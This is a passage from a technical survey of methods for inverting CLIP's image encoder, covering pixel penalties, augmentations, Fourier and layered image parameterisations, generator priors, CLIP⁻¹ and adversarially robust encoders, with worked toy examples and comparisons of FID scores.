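A pattern that raises $f$ only at very precise pixel values contributes little to $\hat f_\sigma$. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) compared the pixel gradients of ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 with those of a version smoothed in this way. The ordinary gradients had no visible relation to the text and showed the outlines of the square patches into which this type of encoder divides its input. Smoothing made the squares somewhat fainter and brought the gradients somewhat closer to the text, so noise alone is a weak fix.

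### Total variation and L1 penalties

Penalties are older than augmentations in this line of work. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed photographs from their encodings. They reasoned that a network trained to recognise things may discard much of the low-level structure of an image, so the search has to get that structure from somewhere else. Their main penalty was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

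$$\mathrm{TV}_\beta(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for a colour image the program sums the result over the colour channels. With $\beta=1$ and a single row of pixels, the formula reduces to the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1 for the pattern $a$ and 3 for the checkerboard $c$. On four pixels, the penalty therefore only offsets the toy encoder's threefold preference for the checkerboard. In a larger, more realistic image with 224 pixels per row, an alternating pattern has 223 jumps in each row, while a half-light, half-dark pattern of the same strength has one. If the encoder's preference were still threefold, the alternating pattern would incur about 74 times the penalty for the same gain in score.

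The exponent $\beta$ determines how heavily the penalty weighs sharp edges relative to gradual changes. With $\beta=1$, a single jump from 0 to 1 incurs the same penalty as ten steps of 0.1, so sharp edges can survive. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left isolated spikes in reconstructions from networks that subsample the image. With $\beta=2$, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the total for the ten small steps is only 0.1. This removed the spikes but made the picture look washed out, because it penalises edges more than gradual changes. With either exponent, too large a weight on the penalty destroys details such as fur, foliage and lettering, which also consist of differences between neighbouring pixels.

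The L1 penalty acts on the pixel values themselves:

$$\|x\|_1=\sum_i |x_i|$$

An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the pixels, pulls faint and strong values towards zero with equal force. A faint value that adds little to the similarity therefore shrinks to zero, while a strong value on which the similarity depends can remain. If the penalty is too strong, the image loses contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a related penalty that sums the sixth powers of the values. It barely affects moderate values but rises steeply for extreme ones, so it keeps pixels within a normal range instead of pushing faint ones to zero.

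Both penalties also act on patterns that the encoder doesn't respond to at all. For example, the $0.4d$ added to the result of the plain four-pixel search raises the total variation from 0.8 to 1.0 and the L1 norm from 0.6 to 0.8, so a search with either penalty would remove at least some of it. This helps clear away leftover starting noise, but it also means that a smooth, empty background in an inverted image may come from the penalty and is weak evidence about CLIP.

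### Plug-In Inversion and CLIPDraw

A penalty needs a weight, and the right weight varies between networks. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, gives this as the main reason to use augmentations. Another penalty, used in DeepInversion, compares the image's statistics inside the network with averages stored during training. As Kazemi and colleagues point out, it works only for networks with batch normalisation layers, which store these averages, and vision transformers such as ViT-B/32 have none.

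Plug-In Inversion starts with a small image and enlarges it in stages, shifts it by random amounts, and averages the loss over up to 32 copies. It also randomly offsets and rescales each colour channel, an augmentation called ColorShift. Without ColorShift, images were noisy at a low total-variation weight and blurry at a high one. With all the augmentations, the same settings worked for a wide range of image classifiers, regardless of architecture or input size, though the targets were still class labels.

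*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) uses augmentations when optimising a drawing to match a free-form phrase under CLIP. The drawing consists of curved strokes, 256 of them in the main comparison, and gradient descent adjusts their positions, thickness and colours. At each of 250 steps, the program renders the drawing, makes eight copies with random changes of perspective and random crops, and adds up the copies' similarities to the phrase. Without the augmentations, the drawings scored high but were "nonsense when viewed by humans". When the researchers kept the augmentations but optimised pixels instead of strokes, they got interesting textures without coherent shapes.

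Ganz and Elad later measured the difference that augmentations make. They had ChatGPT write 100 artistic prompts and ran CLIPDraw on each, guided by ordinary CLIP. They then tested whether two other CLIP models, which were not used for the drawing, could match each picture to its prompt among the 100. Another model, trained on human ratings of photographs, scored the pictures' appearance from 1 to 10.

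| CLIPDraw guided by ordinary CLIP | Without augmentations | With augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Right prompt picked by a ConvNeXt model | 2% | 31% |
| Right prompt picked by a ViT-H/14 model | 1% | 70% |
| Mean score for appearance | 3.70 | 4.14 |

Guessing would pick the right prompt 1% of the time, so the drawings made without augmentations contained almost nothing that the other models could use. Like Park's BLIP images, this suggests that an unconstrained search mostly exploits quirks of one encoder. With augmentations, the search relies more on features that different CLIP models share. How much more is less certain, because results from the two judging models differ widely for the augmented drawings, and neither model can replace human judges.

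The augmented drawings could still be surprising. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. Both "hamburger" and "jogging" were among the words that CLIP rated closest to the finished drawing. Frans and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate behaviour they found interesting, so the examples don't indicate how often it occurs.

Frans and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarity to an unwanted phrase from the objective, at 0.3 times the weight of the main phrase. Subtracting "Purple" and "Red" turned a purple and red torii gate mainly green. In many other cases the extra phrase had little effect. They found no phrase, such as "a low-quality drawing", that reliably improved the pictures when subtracted, so this could not replace the augmentations.

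### The recipe of Kazemi and colleagues

Kazemi and colleagues returned to plain pixels and got recognisable scenes, mostly from OpenAI's ViT-B/16. With penalty weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, their objective is

$$\max_x\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(V(A_i(x)),T(p)\big)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\lambda_2\,\|x\|_1$$

Their paper prints the penalties with a plus sign, but inside a maximisation that would reward noise, so they must mean subtraction. The procedure runs as follows:

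1. Encode the phrase and keep its embedding as the fixed target.
2. Fill an image of 64 by 64 pixels with random noise.
3. Make a batch of identical copies of the image and augment each copy separately, with the settings in the table below.
4. Encode the copies, average their similarities to the target, and subtract the two penalties.
5. Update the pixels of the single underlying image with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1.
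6. Repeat from step 3 until 3,400 updates are complete, enlarging the image to 128 by 128 pixels at update 900 and to 224 by 224 at update 1,800.

| Augmentation | Setting | Chance of use on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 30 degrees either way | 100% |
| Shift | up to 10% of the width and height | 100% |
| Scaling | between 0.7 and 1.2 times the size | 100% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 0.4 each, a change of up to 40% | 100% |
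| Hue | 0.1 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | added to the pixel values | 50% |

The copies in step 3 start out identical, so they need different random changes, or averaging them would achieve nothing. Kazemi and colleagues used the programming library PyTorch, whose standard augmentations apply one random change to a whole batch. For the augmentations, they therefore used another library, Kornia, which draws a new change for each copy.

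The paper doesn't specify the number of copies or the penalty weights, but the example command in the instructions for the paper's code gives some of these values. As reproduced by zer0int (2024) in *CLIPInversion*, an adapted version of that code, the command uses 13 copies per step and a total-variation weight of 0.005. At those settings, one picture takes 44,200 passes through the image encoder. The adapted version also includes a script that starts from an image instead of a phrase, and its example uses a total-variation weight of 0.0005, so hand-tuning is evidently still necessary even with augmentations.

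The growing resolution also constrains the image. ViT-B/16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the program has to enlarge a 64-pixel image before encoding it, and each original pixel then covers an area 3.5 pixels wide. For the first 900 updates, the search cannot produce a checkerboard finer than that. The finest patterns become possible only in the last 1,600 updates, when large shapes are already in place.

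The recipe uses more than thirteen times as many updates as the failed pixel test in CLIPDraw, along with more copies, different augmentations, the two penalties and the resolution schedule. Kazemi and colleagues don't remove these changes one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them improved the result.

### The averaging objection

When CLIP sorts or labels a photograph, it normally encodes the photograph once, unaltered. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, object that a search over augmented copies optimises an average over several altered images, which doesn't correspond to the embedding that the encoder gives the finished picture. They are criticising a pixel method by Ganz and Elad, but the objection applies equally to the recipe above.

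A line of algebra makes the objection precise. Let $\hat e_i$ be the embedding of copy $i$, divided by its length, and let $t$ be the target, also of length 1. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat e_i\cdot t=\bar e\cdot t,\qquad \bar e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat e_i$$

So the search moves the average embedding $\bar e$ towards that of the phrase, but $\bar e$ need not be the embedding of any image. The score still rewards agreement between the copies. If two copies have embeddings 60 degrees to either side of the target, their average points exactly at it but has length 0.5, so the score is 0.5 rather than 1.

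The augmentations can hide some of CLIP's associations from someone interpreting the image. If CLIP connects a phrase with one exact shade of green, random colour changes weaken that association in the average over copies. Rotation and rescaling may similarly weaken an association with small lettering. Objects at the edge of the frame also count for less, because shifts and enlargements push them out of view in some copies. CLIP may therefore associate a phrase with something that is missing from the inverted image.

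Measurement can answer much of the objection. An interpreter can encode the finished picture once, without augmentations, and compute its similarity to the phrase. If the similarity is high, the picture also solves the original problem, though it is not necessarily the best solution. The four-pixel example showed that optimising the right quantity does not by itself make the plain search more informative. The interpreter can also apply the same augmentations to real photographs and see how much their similarities change. If they change little, the averaged score is a fair substitute for the ordinary one on the kind of image people use CLIP for.

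Croce and colleagues tested the averaged method with 1,000 Adam steps and 32 copies altered by colour changes, shifts and cut-out patches. Ordinary CLIP then produced interpretable images, whereas a direct search had produced mostly noise. The images still had much more fine-grained noise than those from the approach they prefer, which uses encoders fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes. Such an encoder needs no averaging, but fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, so this approach also departs from the model that people use.

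How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Croce and colleagues study CLIP as a measure of how similar images look, including for filters that detect unsafe images. Predicting what such a filter will accept requires the score of the single, unaltered image, including any effect of noise patterns. The averaged search is better for finding out which objects CLIP associates with a phrase, provided that the finished picture still matches the phrase when encoded on its own.

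## Changing how the image is represented

A search for an image doesn't have to adjust the pixel values directly. It can adjust any set of numbers $\theta$ from which a program computes the pixels, provided the computation is differentiable, so that backpropagation can carry the gradient through it. If $g(\theta)$ is the resulting image, the search becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\;\cos\big(V(g(\theta)),T(p)\big)$$

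Changing the representation can make the picture look entirely different, even though the score is the same as before. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, gives several reasons. Some representations can produce only certain images, which limits the search to those. Others can produce any image but make some easier to reach. This matters a great deal for CLIP because many images match a phrase almost equally well, so the search tends to end at the first good match it reaches.

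Every representation therefore acts as an image prior, and a prior may add things to the picture that CLIP doesn't associate with the phrase. This risk tends to be greater the more the prior has learned from real images. For example, a network trained on photographs of the coast can add a seagull to a picture of a lighthouse, which a rule that favours broad shapes cannot do.

### Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours

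The Fourier transform, written $\mathcal F$, expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (how often it repeats across the image), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine texture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised the coefficients $z$ of these waves instead of the pixels:

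$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

The scaling factors $w$ are larger for low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy. The symbol $\odot$ means each coefficient is multiplied by its own factor. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. They measured these correlations in the training images and optimised three uncorrelated mixtures of the channels.

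A gradient step on $z$ changes each wave in the image by $w^2$ times as much as a step on the pixels would, because $w$ multiplies the gradient and then multiplies the change again when the program rebuilds the image. In the four-pixel example, the half-light, half-dark pattern $a$ repeats once across the image and the checkerboard $c$ repeats twice. If $w$ is 1 divided by the frequency, the checkerboard's part of the update shrinks to a quarter, so the first update is proportional to $a+0.75c$ instead of $a+3c$. The checkerboard's share of the squared change falls from 90% to 36%.

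This technique, called preconditioning, changes the direction of steepest ascent but not which images score best. The checkerboard will still return if the gradient pushes towards it for long enough. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes the result. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it was slow rather than stuck. But when they turned off every other aid, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns. In the four-pixel example it clearly changes the result, because the search practically finishes before the slower patterns catch up.

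The only information this prior takes from photographs is a small table of colour correlations and a rule about frequencies. It can affect the colours and smoothness of an inverted image, but it contains no information about objects. Olah and colleagues' standard procedure combined this prior with shifting, rescaling and slightly rotating the image at each of its 2,560 steps.

### MACO

The Fourier method worked well on the networks of its time but poorly on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and extra augmentations didn't solve the problem.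 ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the CLIP encoders that studies of inversion use most, are also vision transformers, so they may well have the same problem.

Fel and colleagues responded by fixing the magnitudes and letting the search adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the average magnitude of each wave over the ImageNet photographs. The method is called MACO, for magnitude-constrained optimisation. It is based on psychology experiments which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also halves the number of values to optimise and needs only two augmentations, random crops and added noise.

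In the four-pixel example, fixed magnitudes would keep the checkerboard's share of the image constant, and the search could only swap its light and dark pixels. MACO would also remove the leftover pattern $d$, which the plain search never does. This pattern is the same wave as $a$, moved by one pixel, so a change of phase turns one into the other. All the image's energy at that frequency therefore ends up in the readable shape.

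Fel and colleagues made MACO and Fourier images for 500 ImageNet classes from a transformer called FlexiViT and showed them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned between 64% and 96% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 25% to 61% of the Fourier images. FID improved only from 250 to 231, so the images were still very unlike photographs. The researchers also asked 174 people to guess which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a given output more strongly. People who had seen MACO images for that output guessed better than those who had seen Fourier images. Seeing Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

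MACO's prior is still only a list of average magnitudes, which contains no objects, but it is strict enough to exclude some correct answers. An image of a plain white wall has almost no energy except in its overall brightness, so MACO cannot produce one, even if that is what CLIP associates with the phrase "a plain white wall". Fel and colleagues similarly acknowledge that revealing a misleading feature on which a network relies may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. They tested MACO on image classifiers, so its performance on CLIP is uncertain.

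### Big Sleep and VQGAN-CLIP

A trained image generator is a much stronger prior. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a student group's history of the art scene that grew up around CLIP, programmers and artists were steering generators with CLIP within a day of its release in January 2021. A couple of weeks later, the artist and researcher Ryan Murdock released Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with the generator BigGAN. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a profile by an artists' residency, also credits him with the idea of combining CLIP with VQGAN, the generator that became the usual choice that spring.

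BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Once trained, it turns a vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Big Sleep keeps both BigGAN and CLIP fixed and searches for the vector whose image best matches the phrase:

$$\max_z\;\cos\big(V(G(z)),T(p)\big)$$

VQGAN represents an image as a grid of vectors. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and decodes the grid into pixels. The codebook works like a vocabulary of local textures and shapes. The search can arrange these in any way, so it has more freedom than with BigGAN but less than with raw pixels.

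Even this prior was not enough on its own. Crowson and colleagues found that VQGAN's images tended to be unstructured without further constraints. Averaging over augmented copies helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the grid's values,

$$\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i z_i^2$$

and gradually reduced its weight $\alpha$ during the 400 steps of the search. A trained generator, then, does not entirely stop the search from exploiting the encoder.

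The results were popular with artists and matched the prompts well. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched twelve prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, while the best of the three systems they compared it with, a version of OpenAI's GLIDE, averaged 3.3. The other systems had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of five images from each but used VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt. However, the researchers chose the prompts themselves and used only twelve.

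These ratings don't show which network supplied which parts of the image, a problem that also arises with diffusion models. If a search for "a lighthouse" produces waves, they may come from CLIP or from the generator. The generator has roughly 77 million weights, which is plenty of capacity for such knowledge. VQGAN-CLIP has 227 million weights in total, and about 150 million of them belong to CLIP.

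Informal evidence from the art scene indicates that both the generator and CLIP affect an image's style. When artists replaced BigGAN with VQGAN and kept CLIP, the style changed abruptly. ML Berkeley describes the new images as looking less like paintings and more like sculptures. That difference must have come from the generators. But artists also found that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to software for making video games, made VQGAN's images look more realistic. The generator stayed the same and only the phrase changed, so this difference evidently came from CLIP.

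Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate a learned generator's contribution to an image from CLIP's. This is a little too strong, since replacing one network at a time gives some information. Still, a single image made with such a generator is poor evidence about CLIP, however attractive it is.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker removed the trained generator and kept the idea of searching through something other than pixels. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds an image from a stack of layers. The coarsest layer is a single pixel and the finest has 224 by 224. With $P_r$ for the layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels and $\rho$ for the set of resolutions, the image is

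$$I=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r\in\rho}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The program enlarges every layer to full size and adds them together, and $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values in range as before. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at once. Kazemi and colleagues' recipe also moves from coarse to fine, but in stages, so fine detail is impossible at first, whereas in Direct Ascent Synthesis the finest layer is available from the first step.

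A small addition to the four-pixel example shows why this helps. Leave out the $\tanh$ and add a coarse layer of two values, $p$ and $q$, which the program enlarges to $(p,p,q,q)$. Without the common factor of 10, the pixel gradient at the start is

$$a+3c=(2,\,-1,\,1,\,-2)$$

The gradient for $p$ is the sum of the gradients of the two pixels it controls, which is $2-1=1$. For $q$ it is $1-2=-1$. The coarse layer therefore adds $(1,1,-1,-1)$ to the image, which is $2a$. It adds no checkerboard, because the checkerboard's light and dark pixels cancel within each block. The fine layer still adds $a+3c$, so the whole update is

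$$2a+(a+3c)=3a+3c$$

The readable shape and the checkerboard now change the image by equal amounts, so the checkerboard's share of the squared change falls from 90% to 50%.

The effect can be far larger in a real image. In a layer of 2 by 2 pixels, each value controls a quarter of the full image, or 12,544 pixels. If the program enlarges the layer by repeating pixels, this layer alone makes a pattern that is light on the left and dark on the right grow 12,544 times as fast as the finest layer would, but it does nothing for a fine checkerboard. To outweigh this, an encoder would have to respond far more strongly to fine patterns than to coarse ones.

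The layers don't rule out any image, because the finest one can represent every image by itself. Like the Fourier scaling, they only change how quickly the optimisation moves towards different patterns. The calculation covers only the first step with a linear encoder, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the layers prevent adversarial patterns so effectively in CLIP.

Their standard settings are simple:

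| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | 100 steps of gradient ascent, learning rate 0.2 |
| Copies per step | 32 |
| Random shift | up to 56 pixels in each direction |
| Random noise | standard deviation 0.2 |
| Encoders | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and two open ViT-B/32 models trained on other data |

The program optimises an image of 336 by 336 pixels to leave room for the shifts, and keeps the central 224 by 224. One picture takes 9,600 passes through an image encoder, less than a quarter of the 44,200 in the example command for Kazemi and colleagues' recipe.

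Fort and Whitaker use three pictures to show what the layers contribute. Optimising raw pixels gives an adversarial pattern. Adding the augmentations and the other two encoders gives some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the layers as well gives a natural-looking image. The comparison supports their claim that the layers matter, but one picture per stage is not enough to measure how much. It also adds the augmentations and the extra encoders in the same step, so it doesn't separate their effects. In their experience, neither shifts nor noise was sufficient without the other.

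The power spectrum of a finished image, which gives the energy at each frequency, fell off roughly as $1/f^2$, so doubling the frequency $f$ cut the power to a quarter. Photographs have the same property, whereas static has about equal power at all frequencies. This confirms that the method avoids static, but it is weak evidence about CLIP, because the layers are biased towards coarse patterns by design. An image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum and random phases looks like clouds. The layers contain no information about volcanoes, so to draw one, the search has to find the right phases.

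Nothing in this prior comes from photographs, so recognisable objects in the pictures must come from the encoders. In another test that supports this, Fort and Whitaker used the embedding of an existing image as the target instead of a phrase. The search recovered the image's main objects, composition and colours from those 512 numbers, though fine details differed between attempts.

Fort and Whitaker usually optimised the image for other phrases as well. For many of their examples, they added 0.3 times the similarity to "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" and subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to "multiple exposure". Dramatic lighting in these pictures may therefore come from the additional phrases. They also subtracted the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to produce images with the phrase spelled out in them. The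 pictures therefore leave out lettering that CLIP does associate with the phrase.

### CLIP⁻¹

An image can also be represented by a small neural network that takes a position and outputs the colour there. Evaluating the network at every position draws the picture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimised the weights of such a network until its picture activated a chosen part of an image classifier. Changing one weight affects the whole picture, so large patterns appeared first and details later. *Deep Daze*, an early command-line tool based on another discovery of Murdock's, used CLIP to guide a network of this kind called SIREN.

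D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, developed the approach into a method they call CLIP⁻¹. Their network has five hidden layers of 256 units. Each layer computes

$$z_k=\sin\big(\omega\,\alpha_k\,(W_kz_{k-1}+b_k)\big),\qquad \alpha_k=|W_kz_{k-1}+b_k|+1$$

where $z_{k-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights, and $\omega$ is a constant, set to 25. The sine turns positions into waves, and each further layer can make finer waves from those it receives. The factor $\alpha_k$ lets the frequency vary from place to place. As a result, early layers mainly determine broad shapes and later ones add detail.

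The network has more than 260,000 weights, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A shortage of adjustable numbers therefore cannot be what prevents noise. D'Orazio and colleagues control noise through the starting image and the order in which the search adjusts the layers:

1. Search a collection of captioned web images for the caption closest to the phrase, and take its image.
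2. Blur the image heavily and train the coordinate network to reproduce the blurred version.
3. Draw the network's picture, make 32 altered copies, encode them and average their embeddings.
4. Adjust the weights to bring this average closer to the target. The learning rate is highest for one layer and lower for its neighbours.
5. Repeat from step 3 until 400 updates are complete, moving the peak of the learning rate from the early layers to later ones.

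The training in step 2 also makes the network resistant to changes in its weights. If $f_\theta$ is the picture drawn with weights $\theta$ and $L$ measures its difference from the blurred image, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 0.01\|\theta\|}\;L\big(f_{\theta+\Delta},\,\mathrm{blur}(x)\big)$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change $\Delta$ of up to 1% of the weights' overall size, and the outer minimisation finds weights that still reproduce the image after that change. The later search also changes the weights a little at a time, so starting from these weights should better preserve the image's layout in the early steps.

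The method also makes two corrections based on real images. It rotates the phrase's embedding towards the region of image embeddings and pulls the result towards the embeddings of similar photographs. Like Fort and Whitaker, D'Orazio and colleagues add phrases that describe the desired look.

In step 3, CLIP⁻¹ rescales the average embedding to length 1 before comparing it with the target, so two copies whose embeddings lie 60 degrees to either side of the target score a perfect 1 instead of 0.5. The objective therefore does less to keep the copies' embeddings similar, which weakens one of the safeguards in earlier methods.

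### Comparing FID scores

D'Orazio and colleagues compared their method with others that leave CLIP's weights unchanged. They used 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. In the table, CLIPSIM is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Method | FID | CLIPSIM | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP⁻¹ | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| CLIP⁻¹ from a random start, without the corrections | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
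| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three encoders | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one encoder | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |

The full method has the best FID by a wide margin. But FID measures resemblance to photographs, and CLIP⁻¹ starts from a real image, which gives it an advantage over the methods in the last three rows. The second row is the fairer comparison because it removes the retrieved image and both corrections, leaving a prior that consists mainly of the coordinate network and the order of adjustment. FID rises by 20 points but is still well below that of the other methods. The table does not show how much of the rise comes from each missing part.

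The version in the second row is also the better choice for studying CLIP. It matches the captions more closely than the full method does (46.9 against 38.6), and it cannot take content from a retrieved image. The pixel images of Kazemi and colleagues match the captions best by the same measure, but they have a high FID and the lowest IS. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target embedding.

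In this comparison, using three encoders lowered the FID of Direct Ascent Synthesis from 161.8 to 121.6. Fort and Whitaker call the benefit marginal, possibly because they judged it on a smaller set of hand-written prompts. Using three encoders also makes the picture harder to interpret, because it then shows what the models have in common rather than what OpenAI's CLIP associates with a phrase.

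On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, the methods ranked in the same order by FID. The version without retrieval scored 119.2, ahead of Direct Ascent Synthesis with three encoders at 161.1, but its IS was slightly worse, at 6.6 against 7.1.

D'Orazio and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, but they tested these versions on only 1,000 captions:

| Version of CLIP⁻¹, 1,000 captions | FID | CLIPSIM |
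|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 |
| Without training the start to resist weight changes | 121.0 | 43.0 |
| Without the order from low to high frequency | 185.1 | 30.5 |

The full method has an FID of 107.1 here and 72.5 in the larger comparison. FID depends on estimates of how thousands of features vary together, and these estimates are poor when there are few images, which raises the score. Scores from the two tables are therefore not comparable. The similarity between the 121.0 in this table and the 121.6 for Direct Ascent Synthesis in the previous one is a coincidence of the different sample sizes.

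In the smaller table, the order in which the layers are adjusted matters most. Without that order, stripes appeared almost immediately and remained, because the later layers fitted fine texture before the broad layout had settled. Training the starting point mattered less. Without it, the image matched the caption better, but the layout drifted and distortions built up.

The effect of the number of steps is less clear. The paper reports an FID of 107.1 after 40 steps and 72.5 after 400. The 40-step FID is the same as the full method's on 1,000 captions, although the 40-step CLIPSIM is much lower, at 17.8. One of the entries may be a copying error, or the two rows may use different numbers of captions.

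### Inverting the encoder layer by layer

Another way to shorten the search is to optimise the activations inside the encoder before optimising the image. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the last block of CLIP's image encoder and looks for an input to that block that produces the desired output. This input then becomes the target for the block below. The process continues down to the image and finishes with ordinary optimisation through the whole encoder. Searching through one block is easier than searching through all of them at once, so the final stage starts from a good image.

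Tong and colleagues' procedure takes 200 steps for the layer-by-layer part and 600 for the final stage, compared with 3,400 for a search with the settings of Kazemi and colleagues. They wanted images that would help a model retain old classes while it learns new ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, training with the faster images gave a final accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 80.5% with images from the longer search and 79.4% with none. The shorter search evidently preserves the information that a model needs for training, but accuracy does not measure whether people can read the pictures equally well.

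This method uses a prior that is easy to overlook. For each block, Tong and colleagues store the mean and standard deviation of the inputs that real images produce, and they keep the search close to these values. For old classes, they also take their targets from the distribution of real image embeddings rather than directly from a phrase. The stored statistics bring in information from outside CLIP's weights, even though they contain no recognisable pictures.

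### Separating the encoder's contribution from the prior's

The most direct test is to give the prior the wrong content and see what remains in the picture. D'Orazio and colleagues did this with CLIP⁻¹ by keeping the starting image for "A beautiful lake" and running the search for unrelated captions, such as oranges stacked in a bowl or a pastry shop with cupcakes. The pictures still showed the right subjects. The starting image mainly influenced the layout and, even more strongly, the overall colours. Starting from a neon-lit city at night gave results with more visible flaws.

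This suggests that in the full version of CLIP⁻¹, the objects come largely from the encoder, while the layout and palette depend heavily on the retrieved image. A random start is therefore a better way to test whether CLIP associates "a calm evening" with blue. The evidence is a few example pictures, so this division is only approximate.

Resolution can affect content too. A coordinate network can produce an image at any size, and D'Orazio and colleagues ran some searches at 448 by 448 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The larger image of a monastery on a cliff had a second building that the smaller one lacked. The phrase and the encoder were the same, so the number of buildings in such a picture is weak evidence about CLIP.

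An interpreter can also keep the prior and change the encoder. Fort and Whitaker tried several CLIP models with the same layers and found that some produced particularly bad images, for no obvious reason. The layers therefore cannot make a good image on their own. But an encoder that produces a bad image may still have the association, because the same prior may suit some encoders better than others.

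The best evidence for a specific claim, such as that CLIP associates lighthouses with the sea, would come from repeating the search with several priors that contain no photographs. If waves appear with Fourier coefficients, with stacked layers and with a randomly started coordinate network, no single prior can easily account for them. The absence of a feature is harder to interpret, because all three priors favour broad shapes over fine texture. If CLIP associated a phrase mainly with a fine weave or small print, the search might miss it with all of them.

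## Making the encoder robust first

Researchers can also fine-tune the encoder (train it a little further with a new objective) to respond less to noise-like patterns, then optimise pixels as before. The aim is a robust encoder, whose embedding of an image barely moves under small adversarial changes.

### Training on the worst small change

The standard technique is adversarial training. For each training image $x$, the program looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights so that the output is right in spite of it. With $\theta$ for the image encoder's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the largest permitted change, the objective is

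$$\min_\theta\;\sum_x\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(V_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The inner search uses the same kind of pixel gradient as inversion. The program takes a step that raises the loss, shrinks $\delta$ back if it has grown beyond $\varepsilon$, and repeats this five or ten times. It then takes one ordinary training step on the altered images. Changing the weights may make the old alterations harmless, so the program computes new ones for every batch.

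The four-pixel example shows why this helps. Suppose a training image is $a+0.1c$, the readable shape with a faint checkerboard, and the adversary can add any change of length up to 0.5. The first number in the toy encoder's output, $a\cdot x+3\,c\cdot x$, is 1.3 for this image. The worst change lowers it by $0.5\sqrt{10}\approx1.58$, to −0.28, so the embedding points away from the phrase. An encoder without the checkerboard term gives 1.0 for the unaltered image and 0.5 after the worst change. Adversarial training therefore favours this second encoder. At the uniform grey start, the second encoder's pixel gradient is $10a$ instead of $10(a+3c)$, so the plain search produces the readable shape.

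### Perceptually aligned gradients

Something similar happens in real networks. The pixel gradient of a robust classifier for the class "dog" tends to contain structure that people recognise as dog-like, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe how maximising a class score in an ordinary network generally gives a grainy version of the starting image, whereas in an adversarially trained one it gives an image that closely resembles the class. They found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, or averaging over added noise, so adversarial training is not the only cause.

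The link also holds in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and the classifiers became much harder to attack.

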